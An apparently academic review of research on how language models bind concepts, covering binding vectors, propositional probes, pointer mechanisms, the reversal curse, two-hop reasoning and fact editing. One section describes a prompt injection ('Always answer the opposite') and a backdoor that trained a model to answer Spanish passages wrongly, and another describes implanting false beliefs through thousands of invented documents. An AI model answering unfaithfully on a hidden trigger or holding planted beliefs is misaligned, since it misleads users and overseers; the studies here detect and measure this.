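A model that represents Paris, Tokyo and France must also keep track of which city is in France. Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is called binding, and explaining how a mind or a machine does it is the binding problem. After reading "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," a model could represent Greg, Laura, nursing and physics without representing who has which job, because "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse" contains the same four items. Psychologists ask a similar question about how someone who sees a green square and a blue circle avoids mistaking them for a blue square and a green circle.

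A model may judge a statement about Paris correctly because it stored the fact in training or because the sentence is familiar. Made-up passages about people such as Greg and Laura rule out both explanations. If a researcher pairs names with jobs at random, the training text can't have taught the model that this Greg is a nurse. To answer correctly, the model has to work out the pairing from the prompt and hold it in its activations.

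*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) provided early evidence that models bind concepts into propositions. It reported that a linear probe on the activations of two models, BART and T5, could recover the current properties and relations of the things mentioned in a text. Altering the activations also predictably changed the text that the models generated.

### Labels for pairs

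Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a binding mechanism. They gave LLaMA 30b short passages, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall its capital.

On their account, the model gives the two members of each pair matching labels. The labels are lists of numbers, called binding vectors, and the model adds them to its representations of the items:

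$$\text{Alice: } f(\text{Alice}) + b_0 \qquad \text{France: } g(\text{France}) + c_0$$
$$\text{Bob: } f(\text{Bob}) + b_1 \qquad \text{Thailand: } g(\text{Thailand}) + c_1$$

Here f and g represent the person and the country, while b₀ and c₀ mark the first pair and b₁ and c₁ mark the second. The labels don't depend on which people and countries are involved. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

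If this is right, exchanging the countries should leave the labels unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second passage about other people and countries, then replaced the activation for France in the original passage with the activation for the first country in the second. The model then gave that country's capital as Alice's city, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. They also changed the positions the model assigned to the activations, as though the words had moved. The model still paired people and countries correctly, apart from a slight bias towards whatever came later.

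It should also be possible to swap the labels without changing the countries. The labels can't be read directly, but averaging over 500 passages gives a good estimate of their difference, c₁ − c₀, because the contributions of particular countries roughly cancel. Adding this difference to France's activation gives France Bob's label, and subtracting it from Thailand's gives Thailand Alice's label. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original passage, after correcting for the model's bias towards certain answers.

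| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 99% | 100% |
| **Swap the countries' labels** | 0% | 3% |
| **Swap the people's labels** | 0% | 1% |
| **Swap both** | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the second swap restored the right answers. If the swaps merely damaged the model's processing, two should have done more damage than one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

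Feng and Steinhardt also tried a harder version of the task. They added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA 65b was right 73 to 79 per cent of the time. When they swapped the countries' labels, its accuracy fell to between 25 and 28 per cent, about as low as a complete reversal would make it, so the model used the altered pairing as a premise.

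The labels are not specific to countries either. In passages with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones they had estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 per cent with labels from sentences about the foods people like and 71 per cent with labels from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent for labels from the same task. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, about chance.

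This is the kind of organization that Ada has and Ben lacks, because the model can pair any name with any country without a separate state for each pair. It also nearly satisfies Davies's condition of causal systematicity, because the same representation of France contributes to the answer whoever it is paired with.

Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a fine-tuned model, Tulu-13b, on a multiple-choice task that assigned a letter to each answer, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They copied in activations from a prompt where A stood for "Negative". Copying only those at the end of the word "Negative" was almost enough to change which letter the model gave. The word and its place in the list were the same in both prompts, so if the activation had contained only the word and a label for its place, copying it should have made no difference. The model had instead stored the letter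 itself in the answer's activation. Each of these states belongs to a single pair, which is more like how Ben does it, although the model still had to create it on the spot from an arbitrary assignment of letters.

### Probes that return propositions

A truth probe returns only a verdict, "true" or "false". In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built a probe that returns a proposition, such as the proposition that Greg works as a nurse. They used a tiny world of names, countries, jobs and foods, with between 14 and 60 items of each kind. Every passage described two people and gave each of them a country, a job and a favourite food, so it contained six propositions. The method has three steps:

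1. A linear probe for each kind of item examines the activation at every word. The probe for jobs has one direction per job. It returns the job with the highest score, or nothing if no score reaches a threshold.
2. A binding measure gives a number for any two activations, which should be high if the model has bound them together.
3. For every country, job and food that the first step finds, the method picks the name with the highest binding measure. If "nurse" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura", it returns the proposition that Greg works as a nurse.

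Feng and colleagues found the binding measure by moving the labels of the two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which person went with which country. They then worked out which small changes to a person's activation and a country's activation would together restore the right answer. These changes lay mostly within 50 of the 5,120 activation dimensions. The same 50 dimensions also let them swap the labels of a third person, though they had found the dimensions using only passages about two people.

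They fitted the probes for the model Tulu-2-13b on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories that expressed the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each person. The table gives the percentage of passages with all six propositions right, followed by the overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the passage and the output divided by the number in either. An output that swapped the two people's jobs but got everything else right would have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5.

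| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| **Templates** | 100%, 1.00 | 97%, 0.99 |
| **Short stories** | 93%, 0.98 | 55%, 0.90 |
| **Spanish stories** | 40%, 0.78 | 26%, 0.78 |
| **Templates, told to "Always answer the opposite"** | 7%, 0.49 | 98%, 0.99 |
| **Short stories, same instruction** | 4%, 0.48 | 55%, 0.90 |
| **Spanish stories, after training to answer them wrongly** | 0%, 0.00 | 9%, 0.68 |

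These results depend on the binding measure. When Feng and colleagues replaced its 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the overlap on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score for getting three of the six propositions right (3/9). The probes still found the right names, countries, jobs and foods, but the random measure did not show which person each country, job and food belonged to. On the stories, by contrast, many of the errors came from the first step, identifying the concepts. The food probe found the right foods in only 58 per cent of the Spanish passages.

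Even so, the Spanish results are evidence that these probes detect concepts and not just words, since a probe that had learned only the English word "nurse" would fail on a Spanish story. Beckmann and Queloz describe a more striking case in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where researchers found a direction that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", and in photographs. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions.

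### When the answers were wrong and the probes were right

The last three rows of the table come from attempts to make the model answer wrongly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text the model reads. When the instruction was "Always answer the opposite," the model got all six propositions right in only 4 to 7 per cent of the passages, although its overlap of about 0.5 corresponds to getting four of the six right. The probes were about as accurate as before. In a backdoor attack, someone alters the model so that it misbehaves under certain conditions. Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. It then got no propositions right, but the overlap for the probes fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. They conclude that language models often represent a passage faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully.

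The evidence supports this conclusion, but the prompt injection result is less surprising than it sounds. A model has to know the right answer to give its opposite, and a person given the same task would also keep track of the facts. The backdoor is a better test, though the probes got all six propositions right in only 9 per cent of the passages, down from 26 per cent before the tampering.

The third case was gender bias, tested with passages that stated the sex and job of two people. The model tended to answer incorrectly when these did not fit the stereotypes. The binding measure was also biased, though much less than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects both how the model binds the facts and how it uses them later. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) retested their method in this setting and found that it made the readings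 more robust, especially in passages that contradicted the stereotype.

The remaining bias bears on whether binding vectors are genuine representations. According to Millière and Buckner, most naturalistic theories hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. A theory must also allow the state to be wrong, because otherwise the state is merely an effect of whatever causes it. Binding vectors carry information about who has which job, and the swaps show that the model uses it. If a model binds "nurse" to a woman in a passage where the nurse is a man, it has misrepresented the passage, even if its later output is correct. Such an error is more what we would expect from a genuine representation than from a mechanism that could only break down.

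### Pointers and variables

Later studies looked more closely at how a model retrieves the right item. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two people each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes the cup contains. The right answer is "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob.

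They found a recurring pattern they call a lookback. While reading the story, the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup, which serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model makes another copy of their marks, which serves as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the mark for "second drink". Another lookback uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

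Prakash and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a second story in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea", as it would if the activation contained the answer. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to the question about Carla in both stories, but it is the first drink in the first story, so a pointer to "the first drink" would lead to it. This result is hard to explain unless the model uses pointers.

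If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve information about Carla's actions and update what it attributes to Bob. It can therefore attach a proposition to one character and not to another. This is a limited form of representing a thought without endorsing it, although the thought belongs to a character in a story. The experiments used only cases that the model answered correctly, so they don't show how it fails.

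Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a network acquires binding in the first place. They trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables, along the lines of

$$a = 4, \quad b = 7, \quad c = a, \quad d = c.$$

To find the value of d, the network has to follow the chain from d to c to a to 4 and ignore b. The programs contained chains of up to four steps, along with irrelevant chains. The network first guessed numbers at random, then learned a shallow heuristic that favoured assignments near the beginning of the program, and only later developed a general mechanism for following the chains.

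The middle phase of training illustrates Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry about neural networks. If training had stopped there, the network would have gotten some programs right without being able to bind variables in general. But further training produced the general mechanism. Millière and Buckner describe it as using the network's vector space as "a form of addressable memory", which is close to what a symbol system would have. They add that whether such networks implement a language of thought is still debated.

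### Longer lists

Most of these experiments involve two or three people, and a mechanism that works for two may not work for 20. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists. In one example, they gave the model the passage "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the activation at the last word of the second prompt, in the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the first. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains.

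| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the first passage |
|---|---|
| The place in the list, which is second (positional mechanism) | Jam |
| The person in the question, Ann (lexical mechanism) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, "pie" (reflexive mechanism) | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention can only look back at earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't store anything about tea at Tim's name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs another way to retrieve "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the copied activation contained a pointer by changing the second passage so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not occur in the first. If the activation had contained the word itself, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not.

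With 20 people in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answers of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b, only near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of them, and the other two mechanisms became more important. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the mixture with a formula for the score of the i-th item in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

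The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, the place that the positional mechanism picks out, and it is wider in the middle of the list. The other terms boost the single items that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out, i_L and i_R. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's probabilities, this formula scored about 0.95. A formula that used only the positional mechanism, and assumed it always picks out exactly the right place, scored 0.44, which is worse than a formula that treats all 20 items as equally likely. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

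When the positional mechanism fails, the model tends to choose an item close to the right one. As with the rough estimates of number that Clarke discusses, these errors look like noisy use of a general ability, and so a limit on performance. With about 10,000 tokens of filler text between the items, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and the lexical mechanism also weakened.

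The other mechanisms have had less demanding tests. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses two pairs if their labels are too similar, which suggests that it might confuse pairs more often when there are many of them, but they tested no more than three. The binding measure in the propositional probes did not clearly separate the second person from the third in a passage about three people, and Feng and colleagues concede that their method may be too noisy for more than two people. The stories in the lookback experiments had two characters.

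*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used passages about objects in seven boxes, where later sentences change what the boxes contain. Probes on the final activation of Llama-3.1-70B couldn't reliably recover the contents of all the boxes. The model does not seem to keep a complete list there, which fits the idea that it stores information at the relevant words and looks it up when a question requires it. This does not show that the model fails the generality constraint, because a person who can think about each of seven boxes need not think about all of them at once.

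### Binding and believing

These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that language models have concept-level structure. They show a model combining the same representation of a country with different people and using the result in an inference. They provide much less evidence about predicates. In the propositional probes, the kind of item determines the relation, so "nurse" always yields "works as a nurse". The method could not distinguish "Greg is a nurse" from "Greg married a nurse", and it cannot represent that the dog bit the man rather than the reverse. Feng and colleagues leave the representation of such roles to future work. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* proposes a scheme that includes an index for the relation, which would be closer to what Evans requires.

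Binding concepts into a proposition also doesn't amount to believing it. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a passage when it answers accordingly, but they say that this is only shorthand. The last step of a propositional probe assigns every job it finds to someone, so it can't return the proposition that Greg is not a nurse. Given "Suppose Greg is a nurse" or "Laura wrongly thinks that Greg is a nurse", it would presumably return the same proposition as for "Greg is a nurse". The probe is therefore a poor detector of beliefs, but it is better suited to studying the Generality Constraint, which is about entertaining thoughts.

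The truth directions discussed earlier have the opposite limitation, because they indicate whether a statement is true but not its content. A researcher could combine the two methods by giving a model the passage about Greg and Laura, followed by "Greg is a nurse", and training a truth probe to classify the last sentence as true. If swapping the binding vectors in the passage then made the probe classify the sentence as false, the truth signal would depend on which concepts the model had bound together. If the model's answers changed but the probe's output did not, the probe would be tracking something else, such as whether the words had occurred before.

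Even a positive result would apply only to people described solely in the prompt. On Evans's view, thinking about a particular person requires some way to distinguish that person from everyone else, and the model has only a few sentences of information about Greg. It has far more information about Paris, but most of that comes from its weights, and Feng and Steinhardt treat recalling such facts as a separate problem from binding items in a prompt. A model might therefore be able to combine Greg with any job mentioned in the prompt, yet be unable to use a fact it learned in training in a new combination.

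## Do facts a model has learned carry over to new combinations?

Language models have more trouble combining facts from their training than facts in a prompt. Researchers study this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of new texts. They usually invent the facts, such as a made-up person's biography, so that neither the facts nor their consequences can have appeared in the model's earlier training.

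A model that fails such a test may be unable to form the new thought, which would violate Evans's constraint, or it may form the thought but fail to find the stored fact that shows whether it is true.

### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known failure is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of celebrities appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions correctly.

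| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| **Description, then name** | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| **Name, then description** | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 per cent is low partly because matching a whole description is harder than matching a name. When a model trained on facts with the name first was given the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models and more data didn't help. But when Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed it at least 96 per cent of the time.

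Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This result is more tentative, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that more text doesn't solve the problem because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, so even trillions of tokens will contain many facts in only one order.

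Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because training on "A is B" adjusts what the model predicts after A. The adjustment may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but training doesn't require the model to add information about A to its representation of B.

The reversal curse differs from the failure that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn, in which a mind can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Those are different thoughts, and one can be true without the other. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a proper reversal has to use the inverse relation, because exchanging A and B can give the wrong test. For example, "Mary is John's mother" reverses to "John is Mary's son", not to "John is Mary's mother". A sentence and its proper reversal state the same fact, but a model with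 the reversal curse learns one and fails to infer the other.

The reversal curse is weak evidence against Evans's constraint. The model can process "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" when the sentence is in its prompt, but it can't recall the name when the sentence is absent. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human ordering effect as stark. The failure fits better under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement, because the model treats two wordings of one fact differently.

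### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt. The model could reverse the facts about the fictional celebrities almost perfectly from the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to pick names it had seen at the ends of sentences, whatever the description.

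They then built a richer set of facts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the words with nonsense so that the model couldn't rely on what it had already learned. "Dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, though fewer than the prompt did. Lampinen and colleagues think other facts may have helped the model reach the answer indirectly. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could connect eagles to birds through wings, without reversing the first fact.

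One test by Lampinen and colleagues resembles the case in which Ada learns a new city. The documents stated only which larger category a given category belongs to, and the model had to infer the rest. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are warm-blooded, then gruds are warm-blooded. The model did poorly at this after fine-tuning, and putting the documents in the prompt helped very little. It may still have been able to entertain the conclusion, and they warn that nonsense words may interfere with the model's reasoning.

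Models do not always generalize better from the prompt than from training. In tests on artificial languages defined by grammar rules, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two ways of learning did equally well on material unlike the training examples. For facts about people and things, though, a model seems to combine concepts more freely when the facts are in its prompt. Evans's constraint concerns competence, so a model that can form a thought from the prompt shouldn't count as unable to think it just because it fails to recall it from training.

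### One concept or two?

This defence assumes that the model uses the same concept in both cases, which may be false. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that transformers fail to connect two representations of the same entity. When a model reads "Mary Stone" at the start of a sentence, its lower layers form a representation of her. When it is about to produce "Mary Stone" at the end of a sentence, its upper layers form another. If the two aren't connected, what the model learns about Mary Stone when her name ends a sentence won't be available when her name begins one.

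To test this, Wang and Sun trained transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities and six pairs of inverse relations. The training data included both directions of every fact about one group of entities, but only one direction for the other group. In the first experiment, each entity had its own embedding and no name, so the models received the concepts ready-made. Wang and Sun scored the models by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, which gives 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on the directions left out of training, so transformers can learn to reverse facts.

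Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained the models to predict the names. Accuracy on reversals fell to zero regardless of the network's depth.

They also identify a second problem, which they call entanglement. A model can change its representation of a concept only by changing the weights that produce it, and other concepts use the same weights. Suppose a layer represents concepts a and b through patterns of activity α and β, and that training would like to move them in the directions −g_a and −g_b. With a step size η, the actual change in a is

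$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 g_a \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\, g_b.$$

If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1. So for every two units a moves in its own direction, it also moves one unit in b's direction. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping patterns, so learning about one disturbs what the model has learned about the other.

When Wang and Sun trained a network to predict the representation of the next entity instead of its name, it began to reverse facts. The network did worse when it was deeper or when more entities shared parts of their names, as the entanglement account predicts. Adding a memory layer that keeps names separate improved the results a lot, but only when combined with the new prediction target. The method isn't a general remedy because the researchers had to know in advance where in the network the concepts would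 be.

Overcoming the reversal curse doesn't necessarily produce a single concept either. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a sentence, not only at the end. These models answered reversed questions about fictional celebrities correctly 45 or 86 per cent of the time, depending on the method. But accuracy fell to zero if training never blanked out the first entity in a sentence. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. A linear probe couldn't reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact, though which other facts it confused depended on the method. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

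These results support a good argument that language models lack recombinable concepts. If a model has one representation of Mary Stone as the beginning of a fact and another as its end, then learning that Tom's wife is Mary uses only the second. Learning this doesn't give the model anything it can use to think about Mary as the subject, which is the ability Evans wanted to explain. Such a model would still be very different from Ben, because with 20 names it would need 40 representations rather than one for every sentence. But each representation would be tied to a position, so it would recombine only with those that fit the other positions.

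Having two concepts of one thing doesn't by itself violate the constraint. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet can still think of either one as the subject or the object of a comparison. A representation that could occur only at the end of a fact couldn't fill both roles, so it would fail the strong version of the constraint.

The evidence doesn't show that the representations in large models are so limited. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured a model's states just before it fills in the missing word. That word is different in the two directions, so we should expect some distance between the states even if the model uses the same concepts in both. Preparing to produce a name and having just read it are different processes, but they could use the same concept. To find out whether they do, researchers have to look at what a model does with an entity it has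 retrieved but not yet written.

### Combining two stored facts

To answer a question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to combine two facts by retrieving the spouse, Hay, and then using Hay to retrieve the city, Showing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented couples of this kind. For 450 of them, the training also included the combined question and its answer, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training included only the single facts.

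The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They correctly answered most new questions that combined those facts when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. This failure is now called the two-hop curse.

The order of the layers may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. A model processes text one layer after another and can't go back. If it looks up Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds Hay too late to look up the city. But if the positions of facts were random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first kind of fact into layers 0 to 12 and the second kind into layers 12 to 24, and accuracy barely changed.

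They suggest instead that the model learns Hay as an output when it is trained on Russ's marriage, and as an input when it is trained on Hay's birth. The state that makes the model output "Hay" may not let it look up facts about Hay. Wang and Sun propose the same split for reversal.

Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch show how such a split could arise. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), as summarised by Balesni and colleagues, networks learned to combine two facts if training continued long after they had memorised the examples, but the ability didn't extend to facts that hadn't appeared in combinations during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why with a similar set-up in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Their network saw every fact individually, but only some facts appeared in combined questions. It eventually learned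 to answer new combined questions if the second fact had appeared in other combined questions. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the network stayed close to chance.

The reason seems to be that the network can learn a single fact without storing it in its upper layers. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers retrieve "Showing" from "Hay", and its upper layers only have to turn this into a word. When the question starts from Russ, the lower layers must first find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace, which training never required. Zhang and colleagues greatly improved the results by giving the lower and upper layers the same weights, so that any fact the network could look up in its lower layers it could also look up in its upper layers.

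They also tested whether the network represented the linking entity the same way in different facts. They took the entity's representation from one fact, inserted it into a question that reached the same entity by another route, and checked whether the answer stayed correct. Early in training it usually did not, because the representation depended on which fact had produced it. Later the replacements began to work, at about the same time as the network became able to answer new combined questions. So the network lacked a reusable concept of the entity early in training, and later had one but couldn't always use it to reach the second fact.

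According to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a network can learn two facts from features that have nothing in common and then be unable to combine them. In artificial tests, adding the trivial task of mapping each entity that links two facts to itself fixed this.

Large models do better with facts they learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model combined the two facts about 20 per cent of the time. It had learned the second fact in about 65 per cent of cases, so it made less than a third of the inferences it should have been able to make. But the training text can't have contained the answers, so the model must be able to use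 some of its concepts in new combinations.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied how fine-tuned facts fail to carry over to new combinations. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model says so when asked, but when asked for her country's head of state, it often names the head of state of her old country. In a quarter to a half of its errors, it repeats the newly learned answer, such as "Japan". Shi examined the activation at the end of the phrase that describes the country, in a layer the model reads from when it looks up the head of state. In one model, fine-tuning left this activation closer to the old entity than to the new one in 62 per cent of the questions.

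Shi then replaced that activation with the original model's activation for a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan." In the same model, this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent, slightly above the 51 per cent the model achieved with its original facts. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. Shi also devised a training method that makes the model's state at "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" match its state on reading "Japan". The table shows accuracy on combined questions in three models.

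| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original facts, before any change** | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| **New facts, ordinary fine-tuning** | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **New facts, Shi's method** | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The replacement experiment is close to the test of moving Tokyo's representation from "Tokyo is old" into a statement about location. A representation of Japan from a sentence that mentions no head of state gave the model what it needed to name one. This is good evidence that the models have a reusable representation of entities like Japan, and that ordinary fine-tuning fails to connect the new fact to it. It also confirms part of the opponent's case, since learning to say "Japan" is different from learning to treat someone's country as Japan. The test is imperfect, because the model missed almost half the answers even with the right representation in place.

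Models can also struggle to combine facts that are all in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, three people's birth years and three statements about who was born in the same year as whom. When finding a birth year required linking two of these facts, even the best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Ordinary pretraining seems to teach this kind of inference slowly.

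None of this shows that a model can't entertain the thought that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. The models that failed to answer immediately understood the question well enough to answer it in steps. They could form the thought but didn't draw the inference when answering immediately, and Evans's constraint doesn't require a thinker to draw every inference that their beliefs support.

### Changing a stored fact

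If someone learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, they should also change their mind about which country it is in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for such further changes and a set of tests for them called RippleEdits. Methods that edit a model's weights often failed to produce consistent changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

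*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists six criteria used in these tests. Two check that the edit leaves other facts alone, and one covers the logical consequences of the new fact. Another checks whether the change still holds when the question uses a different name for the same subject. A model that fails this one may still have the relevant concepts, because a person can learn something about Cassius Clay without knowing that he is Muhammad Ali. The remaining two check whether the model can combine the new fact with others. Shi's results suggest that failures on these two can come from the way the edit changed the model. If the edit changes the model's answers about Lena Hart's country but the rest of its processing still relies on her old one, a failure is little evidence about the concepts the model had before.

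In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts more thoroughly. One was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. To look for effects where the temperature hadn't been mentioned, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

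Direct editing did badly on all of these. The other two methods changed the model's answers even in estimates several steps removed from the claim, except when the claim contradicted basic science. But beliefs from the prompt disappeared when another model argued against them, while those from the documents usually remained. Longer reasoning didn't remove them either. One reasoning model acknowledged that 350°F was the usual advice but chose 450°F after considering both.

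Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes, which mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. In a stricter test they searched for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from genuine truths. They couldn't find one for the most plausible implanted claims, but could for most of the others. The direction they found responded partly to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. (It also responded to how ordinary a text sounded, and the invented documents contained many words expressing surprise.)

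A belief about cakes that also affects estimates about maintenance budgets suggests reusable concepts, because Ben could manage this only if someone had given him an entry for maintenance budgets too. But the invented documents were designed to include the background and implications of each claim, and Slocum and colleagues found that the documents' variety was a key reason the beliefs spread. A thinker like Ben would also benefit from 40,000 varied entries. The more remote estimates are better evidence for concepts, because the documents are less likely to have covered them. For instance, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

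A belief implanted this way could still affect some tasks and not others. A model trained to believe the false law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Does written reasoning remove the failures?

By 2026, most leading models could write out their reasoning before answering, which removes much of the two-hop problem. If a model writes "Russ is married to Hay", the name "Hay" becomes part of the text it reads, and it can then recall Hay's birthplace as it would if asked directly.

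Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on thousands of documents about nonsense categories and then trained it to search its memory by writing out its reasoning. On questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of categories it had never practised on. A model trained instead on ready-made inferences from the first set did not improve on the second.

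Written reasoning helps much less with reversal. When the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it listed one celebrity after another, recalled what each was known for, and rejected those who didn't fit. This works only if the model lists the right name and checks it correctly, and its accuracy on a single attempt was low. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect the cause is how transformers store facts when they learn by predicting the next token. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and probably do better, but most of them learn in the same way.

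In *Omanic* (2026), models that answered directly got only about 60 per cent of multi-step questions right, even when they knew every step. Writing out the steps reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, and later steps remained more fragile than earlier ones.

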